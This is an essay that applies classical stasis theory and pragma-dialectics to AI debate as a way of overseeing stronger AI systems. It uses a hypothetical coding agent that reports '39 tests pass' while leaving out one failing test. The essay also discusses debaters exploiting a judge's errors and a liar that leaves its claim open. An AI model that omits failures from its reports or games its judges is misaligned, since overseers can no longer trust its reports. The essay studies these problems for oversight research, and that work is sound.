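# Argumentation theory's rules for well-posed disputes, applied to AI debate as a method of oversight

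## What is AI debate, and what does it take for granted about the question?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge, often a human, who is less capable or less informed than they are. The judge picks the winner, and developers can use the verdict to check an answer or as the reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when language models were still too weak to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since trained a large language model on debates judged by a weaker model, aiming to stop the trained model from learning to exploit the judge's mistakes (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026).

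AI debate responds to a weakness in human feedback. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate outputs and training the model to produce more of what the raters liked. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how much a supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and can recognise success in others they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. In harder tasks, even a fully explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. In *Writeup*, an account of experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this situation to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. Researchers call the problem of giving accurate feedback in such cases scalable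 oversight.

### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters, by custom Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so the game is zero-sum.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". One model can learn by playing both sides against itself, as Go programs do. After training, developers can use the opening answer without running the rest of the debate. To save human time, a second model that predicts human verdicts can judge most of the training games.

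The standard example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge now favours Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and gives up. If Alice had said at her second turn that Hawaii was better still, she would have lost, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. Holding debaters to their first answer is harsh by the standards of human conversation, where people learn from each other as they talk, and it makes sense only for debaters who already know their best arguments.

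AI debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater who defends a false answer will usually face an opponent who can expose the flaw, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical and say it may be true in some settings and false in others.

A lie is easier to refute if the refuter doesn't have to review the whole subject. The full case for an answer is a vast tree of arguments, objections and replies, but a single debate follows one branch down to a claim small enough to check. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million. She must also state how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a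 count for each part, Bob points again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and then test whether that one number is prime.

Irving and colleagues generalise the example by analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to quick computations can solve only fairly easy problems alone. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

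The 2018 paper includes one small experiment in which two programs debated. Both saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When one honest program and one liar chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% if the liar could leave its claim open and win with any wrong guess. Part of that difference arises because a declared lie leaves the judge two digits to choose between instead of ten. Still, a liar that can change its claim partway through is harder to beat, and the same problem appeared again when people began debating in words.

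### What has to be true of the question

Debate assumes that one answer to the question is better than another. In the PSPACE result this is guaranteed, because the judge is a program that returns true or false for every statement and has no output for "that depends on what you mean". Questions in ordinary language may not have a better answer. The examples in the 2018 paper include "What is the best article about cats?" and whether to interview a job applicant called Eve. Even the vacation question has a better answer only because the judge is the traveller, who can judge the answers by their own tastes.

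Barnes and colleagues wanted physics puzzles with "clearly one right answer" and found this harder than expected. Several promising questions turned out to be underspecified, which the team noticed only when they prepared the dishonest side and found a reasonable case for the supposedly wrong answer. One of their puzzles asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. In fresh water the level stays the same. In sea water it rises slightly, because meltwater is less dense than sea water. Which debater is lying can therefore depend on the type of water, even when the question doesn't specify it.

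The judge and the debaters must also read the question the same way. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), describe an informal debate between experts on whether two classes of computational problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. A layperson who sat in on the debate misunderstood the question and so picked the debater who was lying. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected an easy mistake. In a second debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout.

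Finally, the judge has to be able to settle the last claim the debate narrows to. Irving and Askell give the extreme case of a coin flip that both debaters have seen and the judge has not. The judge learns nothing from the argument because there is nothing to check. Milder versions are more likely in practice. For example, both debaters may accept a premise that the judge rejects, and since a debate follows only one line of argument, it may never return to defend that premise. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained this way. One key assumption is that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough, which they expect to be among the hardest parts to establish. Random errors in those judgments average out over many training games, but a debater can learn to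 exploit a systematic error.

### Four kinds of defective question

An ambiguous question has two or more distinct readings with different answers. For example, "Who won the US Open in 2022?" could be about men's tennis, which Carlos Alcaraz won, women's tennis, which Iga Świątek won, or golf, which Matt Fitzpatrick won. The guidelines for *ASQA* (2022), a dataset of long answers to ambiguous questions, require a good answer to contain every valid short answer and to explain where the ambiguity comes from. But if Alice defends Alcaraz and Bob defends Fitzpatrick in a debate, the judge has to declare one of them the loser, even though each is telling the truth on one reading of the question.

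A vague question has a key term with borderline cases, even if everyone agrees on how to read the question. Suppose Alice and Bob debate "How many tall people live in Oslo?" using the halving procedure that worked for primes. They split the city again and again until they disagree about one man who is 181 centimetres tall. The judge can measure him to the millimetre and still not know whether he counts as tall. The procedure narrows this dispute as well as it did the one about primes, but it leaves the judge with a borderline case, which can't happen with primes because every number is either prime or not.

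People who agree on the facts and on what the words mean can also disagree because they apply different standards or values. "Should a hospital give its last intensive-care bed to the younger of two patients?" is a contested question of this kind. A debate about it may uncover factual mistakes on both sides and still leave them disagreeing about how much weight years of life deserve against an equal claim to treatment. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements about what is good to persist between people and between cultures even after unlimited reflection. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael rejects the idea that a method for making models truthful would settle such matters by letting us simply ask the model what is right. People value different things, and the arguments worth raising in a debate depend on whose values count.

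A question with a false presupposition takes for granted something untrue, so every direct answer to it is wrong. For example, Albert Einstein won only one Nobel Prize. If two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked when he won his second, Alice might say 1925 and Bob 1930, and a judge who must choose between them will reward a false answer.

The four defects call for different repairs. The person who asked an ambiguous question can fix it by choosing a reading. A vague question needs a stipulated cut-off, which may be arbitrary. For a contested question, somebody has to say whose standard applies. A question with a false presupposition needs to be corrected or withdrawn. Real questions often combine several defects. "Is this model safe to release?" is ambiguous about who is to be safe from what, vague about how safe is safe enough, and contested because people can weigh risk against benefit differently.

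The 2018 game leaves some room for such questions. Debaters choose their own answers, so Bob can say that Einstein never won a second prize. They can also admit ignorance. Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to rank, and Bob would then have to show that Bali has an advantage that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if arguing that nobody can know always wins. To make measurement possible, most later experiments removed both options by giving the debaters two fixed answers, one of them correct.

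### How experimenters measure whether debate tracks the truth

A debate protocol tracks the truth if the judge tends to pick the correct answer, whichever debater defends it. Experimenters test this by comparing the judge's verdicts with an answer key, a set of independently known correct answers. They report judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the key. Accuracy alone is weak evidence that the debate helped, because the judge may have known the answers beforehand.

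One remedy is to measure how well the judge does without help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had a language-model judge answer the same questions without a debate. Where the debaters could consult an article hidden from the judge, they also tested a judge that had read it, which gives a natural upper limit on the judge's performance. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, which also shows when a judge abandons a correct answer because of the debate.

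The other comparison is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert argues for one of two answers, assigned at random, and the judge may question the expert before choosing an answer. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge reads the same amount of argument per round in both set-ups. Consultancy imitates the worst case of human feedback, in which an expert misleads half the time and the supervisor cannot tell when. A judge who always trusts the consultant will choose correctly 50% of the time. Human judges in this experiment did better with debate, but Kenton and colleagues warned in 2024 that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong so often by design. An improvement over the unaided judge is stronger evidence for debate than an improvement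 over consultancy.

A lucky guess and a confident correct verdict count equally towards accuracy, so Michael and colleagues also scored the judges' confidence. A judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally placed on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. Before the deduction for length, a judge who ends at 50% gets −1, and one who puts 80% on the right answer gets about −0.32. Judges maximise their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

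All of these measures require an answer key, which restricts the questions experimenters can use. Irving and Askell point out that debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, since developers who had one would train on it directly. But without one, nobody can measure whether a debate reached the right answer, so experimenters choose questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Many debate experiments use reading-comprehension questions from *QuALITY* (2021), a dataset that excludes any question most annotators marked as ambiguous or unanswerable. Carro and colleagues explain that topics on which people hold strong prior beliefs, such as politically polarised ones, often have no objective answer against which to score a judge, so they chose little-known scientific and technological developments.

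Debate is intended for less tidy questions. Kenton and colleagues trained on mathematics in 2026 so that they could count the judge's errors, but the tasks they say need debate include open-ended research and trade-offs between values. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the method, describes debaters narrowing a disagreement to ever simpler "factual disputes" and leaves value-laden questions to future tests. Buhl and colleagues exclude value judgments from their safety argument. Yet *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on debate protocols, says that human judgment is needed partly because many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions. High accuracy on filtered questions is good evidence that a judge can find an answer when there is one, but it does not help anyone notice that a question has no answer, because a debate over a defective question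 also ends with a winner.

Argumentation theory is the study of how people defend and test claims by giving reasons, including when a dispute is fit to be argued and judged. Rhetoricians, philosophers and lawyers developed it for disputes between people, most of which have no known correct answer to check against. Stasis theory, from Greek and Roman rhetoric, is a method for finding the exact point on which two sides disagree and ruling out cases that have none. In pragma-dialectics, which Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst founded in Amsterdam, the parties are supposed to agree on roles, rules and shared starting points before they argue. Theories of burden of proof, many of them from law, determine who has to support a claim, how strongly, and which answer stands if nobody succeeds. A court can dismiss a case that raises no proper issue, but the judge in the 2018 game has to name a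 winner.

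## How does stasis theory tell whether a dispute is ready to be judged?

Stasis theory is a method for finding the question a judge has to answer by comparing an accusation with the reply to it. Hermagoras of Temnos, a Greek teacher of rhetoric in the second century BC, wrote the first formal version. His book is lost, but Nadeau's *Classical Systems of Stases in Greek* (1959) describes a system that scholars have reconstructed from about sixty quotations in later writers. *Stasis* means "standing still." The two sides stop at the point where one asserts something and the other denies it, which English translators usually call the issue.

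### How a charge and a reply produce a question

In the simplest case, the prosecutor says "You did it", the defendant says "I did not", and the jury must decide whether he did it. Heath (1994), in *The substructure of stasis-theory from Hermagoras to Hermogenes*, stresses that this dialogue is a tool for analysing a case before anyone writes a speech. Trials do not follow its order. If the defendant instead replies "I was justified", the jury must decide whether he was justified, and the prosecutor no longer needs to prove that he did it, because the defendant has admitted it.

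A defendant who admits the act has to give a reason, so the analysis needs a second round. Cicero's example, in his early handbook *On Invention*, is Orestes, who killed his mother:

1. The charge is "You killed your mother."
2. Orestes replies, "I killed her justly."
3. This raises a first question, whether he killed her justly.
4. Orestes gives his ground: "She had killed my father."
5. The prosecutor answers that her crime could have been punished without a son committing another.
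6. The jury must now decide whether it was right for Orestes to kill his mother because she had killed his father.

The second question is much narrower than the first. Nobody needs to argue about who struck the blow or whether Clytemnestra was guilty. Cicero adds that if Orestes gave up his ground, nothing would be left to dispute. Heath argues that this two-round scheme was probably Hermagoras's own, and that later writers changed it because it gave the prosecutor too small a part.

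Cicero also concludes that a matter that raises no issue contains no dispute and cannot properly be called a case. Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria* (first century AD, translated 1920), defines the issue as the most important point in a case, on which the whole matter depends. A long case can contain many smaller questions with their own issues, but he looks for the issue that decides the whole case.

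### The four issues and their order

Hermagoras sorted disputes under four questions, and most later versions of the theory rearrange them. The fullest surviving Greek account is Hermogenes' *On Stasis* (second century AD), also known in English as *On Issues*.

The issue is one of fact when the two sides disagree about what happened. Ancient writers call this conjecture, because the jury has to infer something unclear from a clear sign. In Hermogenes' example, people catch a man burying a freshly killed corpse in a remote place and charge him with homicide. The jury has to infer from the burial whether he was the killer.

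The issue is one of definition when the sides agree on what happened but disagree about what to call it. For example, a man steals private property from a temple. Temple-robbery carries the death penalty, while a thief only repays double. He admits the theft but denies that it was temple-robbery. The *Institutio Oratoria* has a short example of this kind of defence: "I took it, but did not steal it."

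If they also agree on what to call the act, they can still dispute its quality, meaning how serious or how justified it was. Hermogenes divides this issue by how much the defendant concedes. A son whose father disinherits him for studying philosophy denies that he did anything wrong. A defendant who admits a wrong can defend it in four ways. He can point to a benefit that came of it, say the victim deserved it, blame somebody who can be held to account, or blame something that can't be held to account. For example, an ambassador who missed his departure date blames the treasurer, who never paid his travel money, while ten generals who failed to recover their dead after a sea battle blame the storm.

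The last issue is objection, a dispute about whether this case should be heard at all. Cicero's grounds for objection include the wrong accuser, court, time or law. Hermogenes gives the example of a man acquitted of homicide who later consults an oracle. The god answers that he gives no oracles to murderers, and the man is charged again. He objects that the law forbids a second trial on the same charge.

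Rhetoricians never agreed on the number of issues. The *Rhetorica ad Herennium*, an anonymous Latin handbook of about 86 BC, has three: conjectural, legal and juridical. It puts definition and objection under the legal issue, along with disputes about the wording of statutes, as BYU's outline of the handbook shows. Quintilian complains that his fellow teachers disagreed out of a passion for differing from one another. Still, most of the systems include the three questions of whether a thing is, what it is and of what kind it is.

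Hermogenes takes these three in a fixed order. He first asks whether the act is clear. If it is not, the issue is one of fact. If it is, he asks whether anything is missing that would settle what to call the act, and if so the issue is one of definition. Otherwise the issue is one of quality. The order matters because each later question assumes answers to the earlier ones. A speaker who defends an act as justified has conceded, at least for the sake of argument, that it happened and what it was. When the father of a dissolute son goes missing and someone charges the son with homicide, the son can demand proof that his father is dead before anyone discusses the son's character.

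Objection is an exception to this sequence. Hermogenes explains it last, but the defendant has to raise it first, because if it succeeds, the court does not hear the rest of the case. In the oracle case, the jury must decide whether the law allows a second trial before it considers whether the man killed anyone.

### Cases with no proper issue

Hermogenes sets three conditions for a case to have an issue:

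- It involves a person or an act to be judged, or both.
- Each side has persuasive arguments, and the two sides' arguments differ.
- The verdict is neither obvious nor prejudiced in advance, and the jury can reach one.

A case that fails any of these is ill-formed (*asystaton* in Greek), and he lists eight kinds.

| Kind | Hermogenes' example | Why a jury cannot judge it |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | A brothel-keeper catches ten young revellers in a prepared trap and kills them. He stands trial for homicide. | Only one side has forceful arguments. |
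| Wholly equivalent | Two rich young men with beautiful wives each catch the other leaving his house, and each accuses the other of adultery. | Whatever one says against the other also counts against himself. |
| Reversible | One man says he made a loan and wants interest. The other says it was a deposit. The assembly cancels all debts, and the two swap stories. | Each man's earlier argument defeats his present one. |
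| Insoluble | A dream warns Alexander not to trust dreams, and he asks for advice. | Any advice leads to its opposite. |
| Implausible | Socrates keeps a brothel. | Nobody can believe the premise. |
| Impossible | Apollo tells a lie. | The premise cannot be true. |
| Disreputable | A man hires out his wife as a prostitute and sues a client who does not pay. | The claim disgraces the person making it. |
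| Uncircumstantial | A man disinherits his son for no cause. | Neither side has any circumstances to argue from. |

Hermogenes explains what is wrong with the first four kinds. He gives only examples of the last four, and the reasons in the table are the most likely interpretation of them. He says his list may not be complete. A small change can make a case fit to be judged. If one of the two jealous husbands is rich and the other poor, their acts are still identical, but their characters and circumstances now differ, so the speakers have something to argue from.

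He also names three kinds of case that nearly fail but that teachers still set as exercises. In an ill-balanced case, one side is much weaker without being hopeless. A case "flawed in invention" contains a factual error, such as a proposal to appoint a general who is already dead. In a prejudiced case, the jury has a strong reason to ignore the evidence. For example, a woman shows her husband how to reach a tyrant, he kills the tyrant, and he then charges her with adultery. Few jurors would vote against her even if the charge were proved.

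Hermagoras's own list, as Nadeau reconstructs it, had only four kinds of dispute that are not ready to be judged: one-sided, evenly balanced, inconclusive, and deficient. A dispute is deficient when there is too little evidence to make a case. Irving and Askell's coin flip is deficient because the debaters have no evidence to show the judge.

One-sidedness is the awkward item on Hermogenes' list for AI debate. He would reject a case because one side had no reasonable argument, but Barnes and colleagues had trouble with physics puzzles when they found a reasonable case for the supposedly wrong answer. Much of this conflict disappears because Hermogenes means arguments that a jury would find persuasive, and a question that is one-sided to a physicist can look evenly matched to a layperson. Debate is meant for such questions. If the answer is obvious even to the judge, the question is still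 sound, but a debate wastes time. Developers who borrow the list should treat one-sidedness to the judge as a reason to skip the debate and accept the answer.

Hermogenes leaves ambiguity off the list because he thinks a jury can judge it. For example, a man with two sons, Leon and Pantaleon, leaves his property to "pantaleon". Pantaleon reads this as his name, while Leon reads it as two words, *panta Leon*, "everything to Leon". They disagree about what the will means, so the jury has a question to decide. In the US Open debate, by contrast, neither Alice nor Bob has to deny anything the other says. If they argued about which tournament the questioner meant, they would have an issue, and the judge could decide it given some evidence of the questioner's meaning.

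### The coding agent and the failing test

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix the date handling in a payroll program, run the tests and report briefly. The agent runs 40 tests, and one, which checks leap years, fails. Its report reads, "Date handling fixed. 39 tests pass." The developers later hold a debate on the question "Did the coding agent deceive its user when it left a failing test out of its report?" Alice must argue yes and Bob no.

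Bob can reply on any of the four issues.

The agent's defender can dispute the facts by saying that the agent never saw the failure, because the testing tool cut off its output after 39 results. The judge then has to decide whether the failure appeared in the output the agent had when it wrote the report, and a log of what the tool returned could settle this.

On the question of definition, Bob can admit that the agent saw the failure and left it out, but argue that this was not deception because every sentence in the report was true. More logs will not help the judge, who needs to know whether deception includes deliberately using true statements to leave someone with a false belief.

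On quality, he can say the omission did little harm because this test fails at random about one run in ten. He can also shift the blame, as the ambassador did, by pointing out that the agent had standing instructions from the company to leave unreliable tests out of short reports.

On objection, Bob can say that the debate should not go ahead. Perhaps the developers did not keep the record of the agent's reasoning, and without it nobody can tell what the agent was trying to do.

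Only the replies on fact and definition support the answer Bob has to defend. If he says that the deception was excusable, he has conceded that it was deception, so the correct verdict is yes. A judge who feels that the agent did nothing very bad may still vote no. If Bob's objection is right, neither yes nor no is a proper verdict, but the judge can't uphold the objection under a protocol that allows only those two answers.

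Suppose Alice opens with the log, which shows that the tool returned the failure two seconds before the agent wrote its report. Bob goes through the report and shows that each sentence is true. Both may be right, but Alice has proved a point of fact and Bob a point of definition. Neither has answered the other, and the judge votes no.

The developers cannot tell from this verdict what to do next. If the judge doubted the log, they should check the testing tool. If the judge thinks that true statements never deceive, the agent may well do the same thing again, and training on the verdict would reward reports that are accurate but incomplete. If the judge thought the omission was too small to matter, the judge decided a question that nobody had asked.

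Adding judges does not solve the problem. Suppose three judges vote. The first and third define deception as making a false statement or knowingly omitting something, while the second counts only false statements. The first doubts that the agent saw the failure and votes no. The second believes the agent saw it but does not count an omission as deception, so also votes no. The third believes the agent saw it and votes yes. The answer is no by two votes to one, even though two of the judges believe the agent saw the failure and two count a knowing omission as deception. If they had voted on each issue separately, the answer would have been yes.

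### Where the theory falls short

Stasis theory was made for advocates. Cicero says that the purpose of rhetoric is to persuade, and Heath describes the theory's classification of disputes as an aid to choosing an argument strategy. Hermogenes says that it is not the task of rhetoric to investigate what is really and universally just, and many of his cases are themes for practice speeches. When he accepts a case as well-formed, he means that both speakers will have something to say and that the jury will be able to reach a verdict, which is a weaker property than having a correct answer.

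Stasis theory also covered a narrower range of questions than AI debate does. Hermagoras wanted it to include general questions, such as how large the sun is and whether the senses can be trusted. Cicero thought it close to insanity to give orators problems that had exhausted the best philosophers. Debates about physics puzzles or passages of text can still raise an issue of fact, but the ancient examples give little guidance on how a layperson should weigh technical evidence.

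Another weakness is that debaters can choose the issue to suit themselves. Most ancient theorists thought that the defendant's reply did most to determine the issue, and a defendant naturally picks the reply that is easiest to defend. Bob might start by denying that the agent saw the failure, then switch to disputing definitions once Alice produces the log. A debater who can leave the issue open is harder to beat, as was the liar in the 2018 digit experiment that did not have to commit to a digit. The accuser can change the issue too. Heath reports Quintilian's example of a man who justifies a killing by saying that the victim was an adulterer. If the prosecutor denies the adultery, the issue is again one of fact.

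Experts could also disagree about which issue a case raised. In one standard exercise, the law allows a husband to kill an adulterer caught in the act. A man finds a eunuch in bed with his wife, kills him, and stands trial for homicide. Hermogenes classed this as a dispute about definition, because the jury must decide whether what the eunuch did counts as adultery. Others classed it under quality, because the husband says the law permitted the killing. Heath traces the difference to how far each analyst followed the exchange. An analyst who stops at the husband's appeal to the law finds quality, while one who goes on to the prosecutor's answer, that a eunuch cannot commit adultery, finds definition. Labeling the issue of an AI debate from the opening statements alone could lead to the same mistake, so the label needs checking again at the end.

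A judge can reach the wrong verdict even when the issue is perfectly identified. Alice and Bob may agree that their dispute depends on whether the agent saw the failure, and the judge may still misread the log or believe the better speaker. Stasis theory identifies the question the judge should decide, but how well the judge decides it depends on the evidence, the debaters and the judge.

### Using it to screen questions

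The theory is still useful as a filter, mainly because it does not require an answer key. Developers can ask what two debaters disagree about without knowing who is right, so they can screen the difficult questions for which debate is intended. A simple version, adapted from the ancient procedure, would run as follows:

1. Each debater states an answer, reads the other's answer and writes a one-sentence reply to it.
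2. A person who is not debating writes down the question on which the replies clash, and both debaters confirm the wording.
3. That person notes which of the four issues it raises and what both sides concede.
4. If the replies raise two issues, the developers hold two debates, in Hermogenes' order. If the replies do not clash, the question goes back to whoever asked it.
5. The judge's verdict names the issue it decided.

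Stasis theory only requires the debaters to agree on what they disagree about. Pragma-dialectics requires more agreement in its opening stage, before the argument begins.

The filter would catch some of the defects described earlier better than others. It would stop the US Open debate at the second step, because the two answers are compatible. In the debate about Einstein's second Nobel Prize, an honest debater would respond to either date by objecting to the question itself. Both debaters might prefer not to raise that objection, so the person at the second step should also look for objections.

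Vague and contested questions would pass this filter. People who agree that a man measures 181 centimetres can still disagree about whether he is tall, which is a textbook dispute about definition. A disagreement over who should get the last intensive-care bed is a dispute about quality. Hermogenes would let a jury decide both. The filter would at least show developers that these verdicts depend on a definition or standard that somebody has to supply before the judge can rule.

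None of the ancient writers measured whether cases sorted in this way received better verdicts, so the argument for the filter rests on what it would reveal about a debate. The filter can also split one dispute into two debates, which gives judges two chances to err. In the coding case, the developers would first hold a debate on whether the agent saw the failure. If the answer was yes, they would choose a definition of deception and hold a second debate on whether the omission met it. If judges are right 80% of the time in each debate, and their errors are independent, both verdicts will be right only 64% of the time. But the developers would know to check the first verdict against the log and the second against the definition.

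## Which rules of pragma-dialectics do AI debate protocols already follow?

AI debate protocols follow many of the rules that pragma-dialectics sets for exchanging arguments, but few of its rules for agreeing on common ground beforehand and accepting the result afterwards. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, who founded the theory, developed a model of how two people can resolve a disagreement by testing a claim on its merits. They called this model a critical discussion. It is an ideal for analysing real arguments, which rarely match it in every respect.

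### The four stages of a critical discussion

In the simplest case, one person (the protagonist) defends a standpoint and another (the antagonist) doubts it. The coding agent that left a failing test out of its report can illustrate the four stages:

1. In the confrontation stage, the disagreement comes into the open. Alice says that the agent deceived its user, and Bob doubts it.
2. In the opening stage, they decide who will defend what, under which rules and from which shared starting points. They might agree that the log is genuine and that knowingly leaving something out can be deception.
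3. In the argumentation stage, Alice gives reasons and Bob questions them.
4. In the concluding stage, they settle the result. Either Alice withdraws her standpoint or Bob withdraws his doubt.

If Bob also maintains that the agent did not deceive anyone, the dispute is "mixed" and each of them has a standpoint to defend. Visser, Bex and colleagues (2011), in *Correspondence between the pragma-dialectical discussion model and the argument interchange format*, took the first steps towards turning the model into a protocol for software agents. They point out that if a protagonist has to withdraw a standpoint, nobody has yet shown that the opposite is true, and showing it would take another discussion. An AI debate with two fixed answers cannot end this way, because a loss for "yes" counts as a win for "no".

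In the opening stage of this model, the parties settle how a standpoint may be defended and attacked and what counts as success, and they can't renegotiate these rules partway through. If Bob later rejects one of Alice's premises, they check whether it is among the starting points they agreed on. If it is not, Visser and colleagues explain, the parties can check it by a method they chose earlier, such as looking it up in an encyclopedia, or hold a smaller discussion about that premise alone.

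AI debate has counterparts to both of these fallbacks, but not to the list of agreed starting points. Debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues could show the judge short excerpts from a text the judge had not read, and the debate about primes is a chain of smaller and smaller discussions.

### The ten rules

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst wrote a technical version of their rules, with 15 items, and a simpler code of conduct, with ten. The table uses the ten rules as numbered in their 2004 book, *A Systematic Theory of Argumentation*. Rules 7 and 8 are in the opposite order in their 1992 book. The table condenses the wording of the list reproduced in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2009).

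| Rule | What it requires | Closest feature of AI debate | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Don't stop the other side from stating or questioning a standpoint. | Both sides get turns, but many experiments fix the two answers in advance. | Partial |
| 2. Obligation to defend | Defend your standpoint when asked. | Structured formats force a reply to a challenge. | Good |
| 3. Standpoint | Attack only what the other side has actually claimed. | The opponent can correct a distortion at its next turn. | Partial |
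| 4. Relevance | Defend a standpoint only with arguments that bear on it. | The opponent can dispute whether the subclaims support the answer. | Good |
| 5. Unexpressed premise | Don't invent the other side's hidden premises or disown your own. | Cross-examination can make a debater state a premise. | Partial |
| 6. Starting point | Don't misstate what both sides have accepted. | Unchallenged claims count as conceded, but there is no agreed list. | Weak |
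| 7. Validity | Reasoning presented as logically conclusive must be valid. | The judge checks one small step at a time. | Good for simple steps |
| 8. Argument scheme | Use a suitable type of argument, and use it correctly. | The opponent can object, but nobody agrees on suitable types beforehand. | Weak |
| 9. Concluding | Give up a standpoint that failed, or doubts that the other side has answered. | The judge names a winner, and neither debater has to give anything up. | None |
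| 10. Language use | Be clear, and don't deliberately misread the other side. | Cross-examination can hold a debater to one meaning. | Partial |

Rule 1 belongs to the confrontation stage, rule 2 to the opening stage and rule 9 to the concluding stage. Rules 3 to 8 govern the argumentation stage, and rule 10 applies throughout. In this theory, a fallacy is any move that breaks one of the rules and so gets in the way of resolving the dispute.

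Most of the good matches come from structured debate, in which a debater breaks an answer into subclaims and the opponent chooses which to attack. If Alice says that the agent deceived its user because its programmers were careless, Bob can accept that they were careless but deny that this supports her answer, so he doesn't have to refute an irrelevant claim.

Other rules depend on the opponent to notice violations. Bob would break rule 3 if he told the judge that Alice had accused the agent of plotting against its user, when she had said only that it left out a failure. He would break rule 6 if he falsely claimed that both sides accept that true statements cannot deceive. Alice can object to either move, but objecting uses up part of her next turn. In a debate of fixed length, a debater can also make more claims than the opponent has room to answer, then treat the unanswered ones as conceded.

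The weak match on rule 8 matters for questions that nobody can settle by calculation. An argument scheme is a common pattern of argument, such as analogy or an appeal to consequences, and each has its own critical questions for testing it. Suppose Alice compares the agent to an accountant who leaves a loss out of a summary. Bob should ask whether the two cases are alike in the relevant respects. In a critical discussion, they would have agreed beforehand that analogies are admissible and how to test them. In AI debate, the judge, whether AI or human, usually has to decide both matters alone.

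*Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model* (Jacobs, 2020) treats American student debate as a theory of argument in its own right. Student debate enforces its rules much as AI debate does, by having debaters police each other. Unless one of them complains, the judge takes silence as consent and presumes that the other has met every obligation. Jacobs also describes how early contests gave each side a total speaking time to divide as it liked, so some teams said very little in their opening speech and then overwhelmed their opponents in rebuttal. By the 1920s this had become annoying enough that organisers limited the length of every speech. Limits on the length of each turn protect AI debaters from the same tactic.

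### Do untrained judges notice when someone breaks a rule?

If debaters enforce the rules by complaining to the judge, the judge has to recognise a violation when a debater points it out. In experiments that began in the 1990s, van Eemeren and colleagues tested whether people with no training in argumentation share the theory's norms. They wrote short dialogues in which a speaker either broke a rule or made a comparable move that broke none. Respondents rated how reasonable the move was on a seven-point scale and sometimes explained their ratings. Most respondents were secondary school pupils aged 15 or 16.

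The studies covered violations of four of the ten rules: freedom, the obligation to defend, argument schemes and concluding. The table gives some of the Dutch averages. The midpoint of the scale is 4, and lower scores mean less reasonable.

| Move | Rule | Main study | Repeat studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the opponent's character or competence | 1 | 2.91 | 2.32 to 3.08 |
| Casting suspicion on the opponent's motives | 1 | 3.89 | 3.16 to 3.84 |
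| Replying that the opponent is guilty of the same thing | 1 | 4.45 | 3.76 to 4.56 |
| Declaring a standpoint taboo | 1 | 2.79 | 3.18 |
| Calling a standpoint self-evident to avoid defending it | 2 | 3.04 | 2.81 |
| Giving a personal promise in place of a defence | 2 | 3.29 | 3.07 |
| Making a promise that breaks no rule | None | 5.18 | 5.08 |

The ordering of the personal attacks held up well. Respondents in England, Germany, Spain and Indonesia also found an insult less reasonable than a charge of inconsistency. In Indonesia, the averages were 3.21 and 4.21. The researchers worried that their invented dialogues were artificial, so they also used letters from Dutch newspapers and magazines, and respondents ranked the three kinds of attack in the same order. People also adjusted their standards to the setting. In the first study, the charge of inconsistency scored only 3.66 when the speakers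 were having a scientific discussion.

Respondents did not object to everything the theory forbids. One exception was wording a standpoint so that it is immune to criticism, which breaks rule 2. This gap is worrying for AI debate, because a debater could use an evasive claim to defend a false answer for the whole debate, and such a claim is harder to spot than an insult. In *Seemingly Unreasonable Ad Hominem Fallacies and Legitimate Personal Attacks*, Garssen describes the main finding as applying to clear cases of rule violation, but a debater rewarded for winning has an incentive to make its violations unclear.

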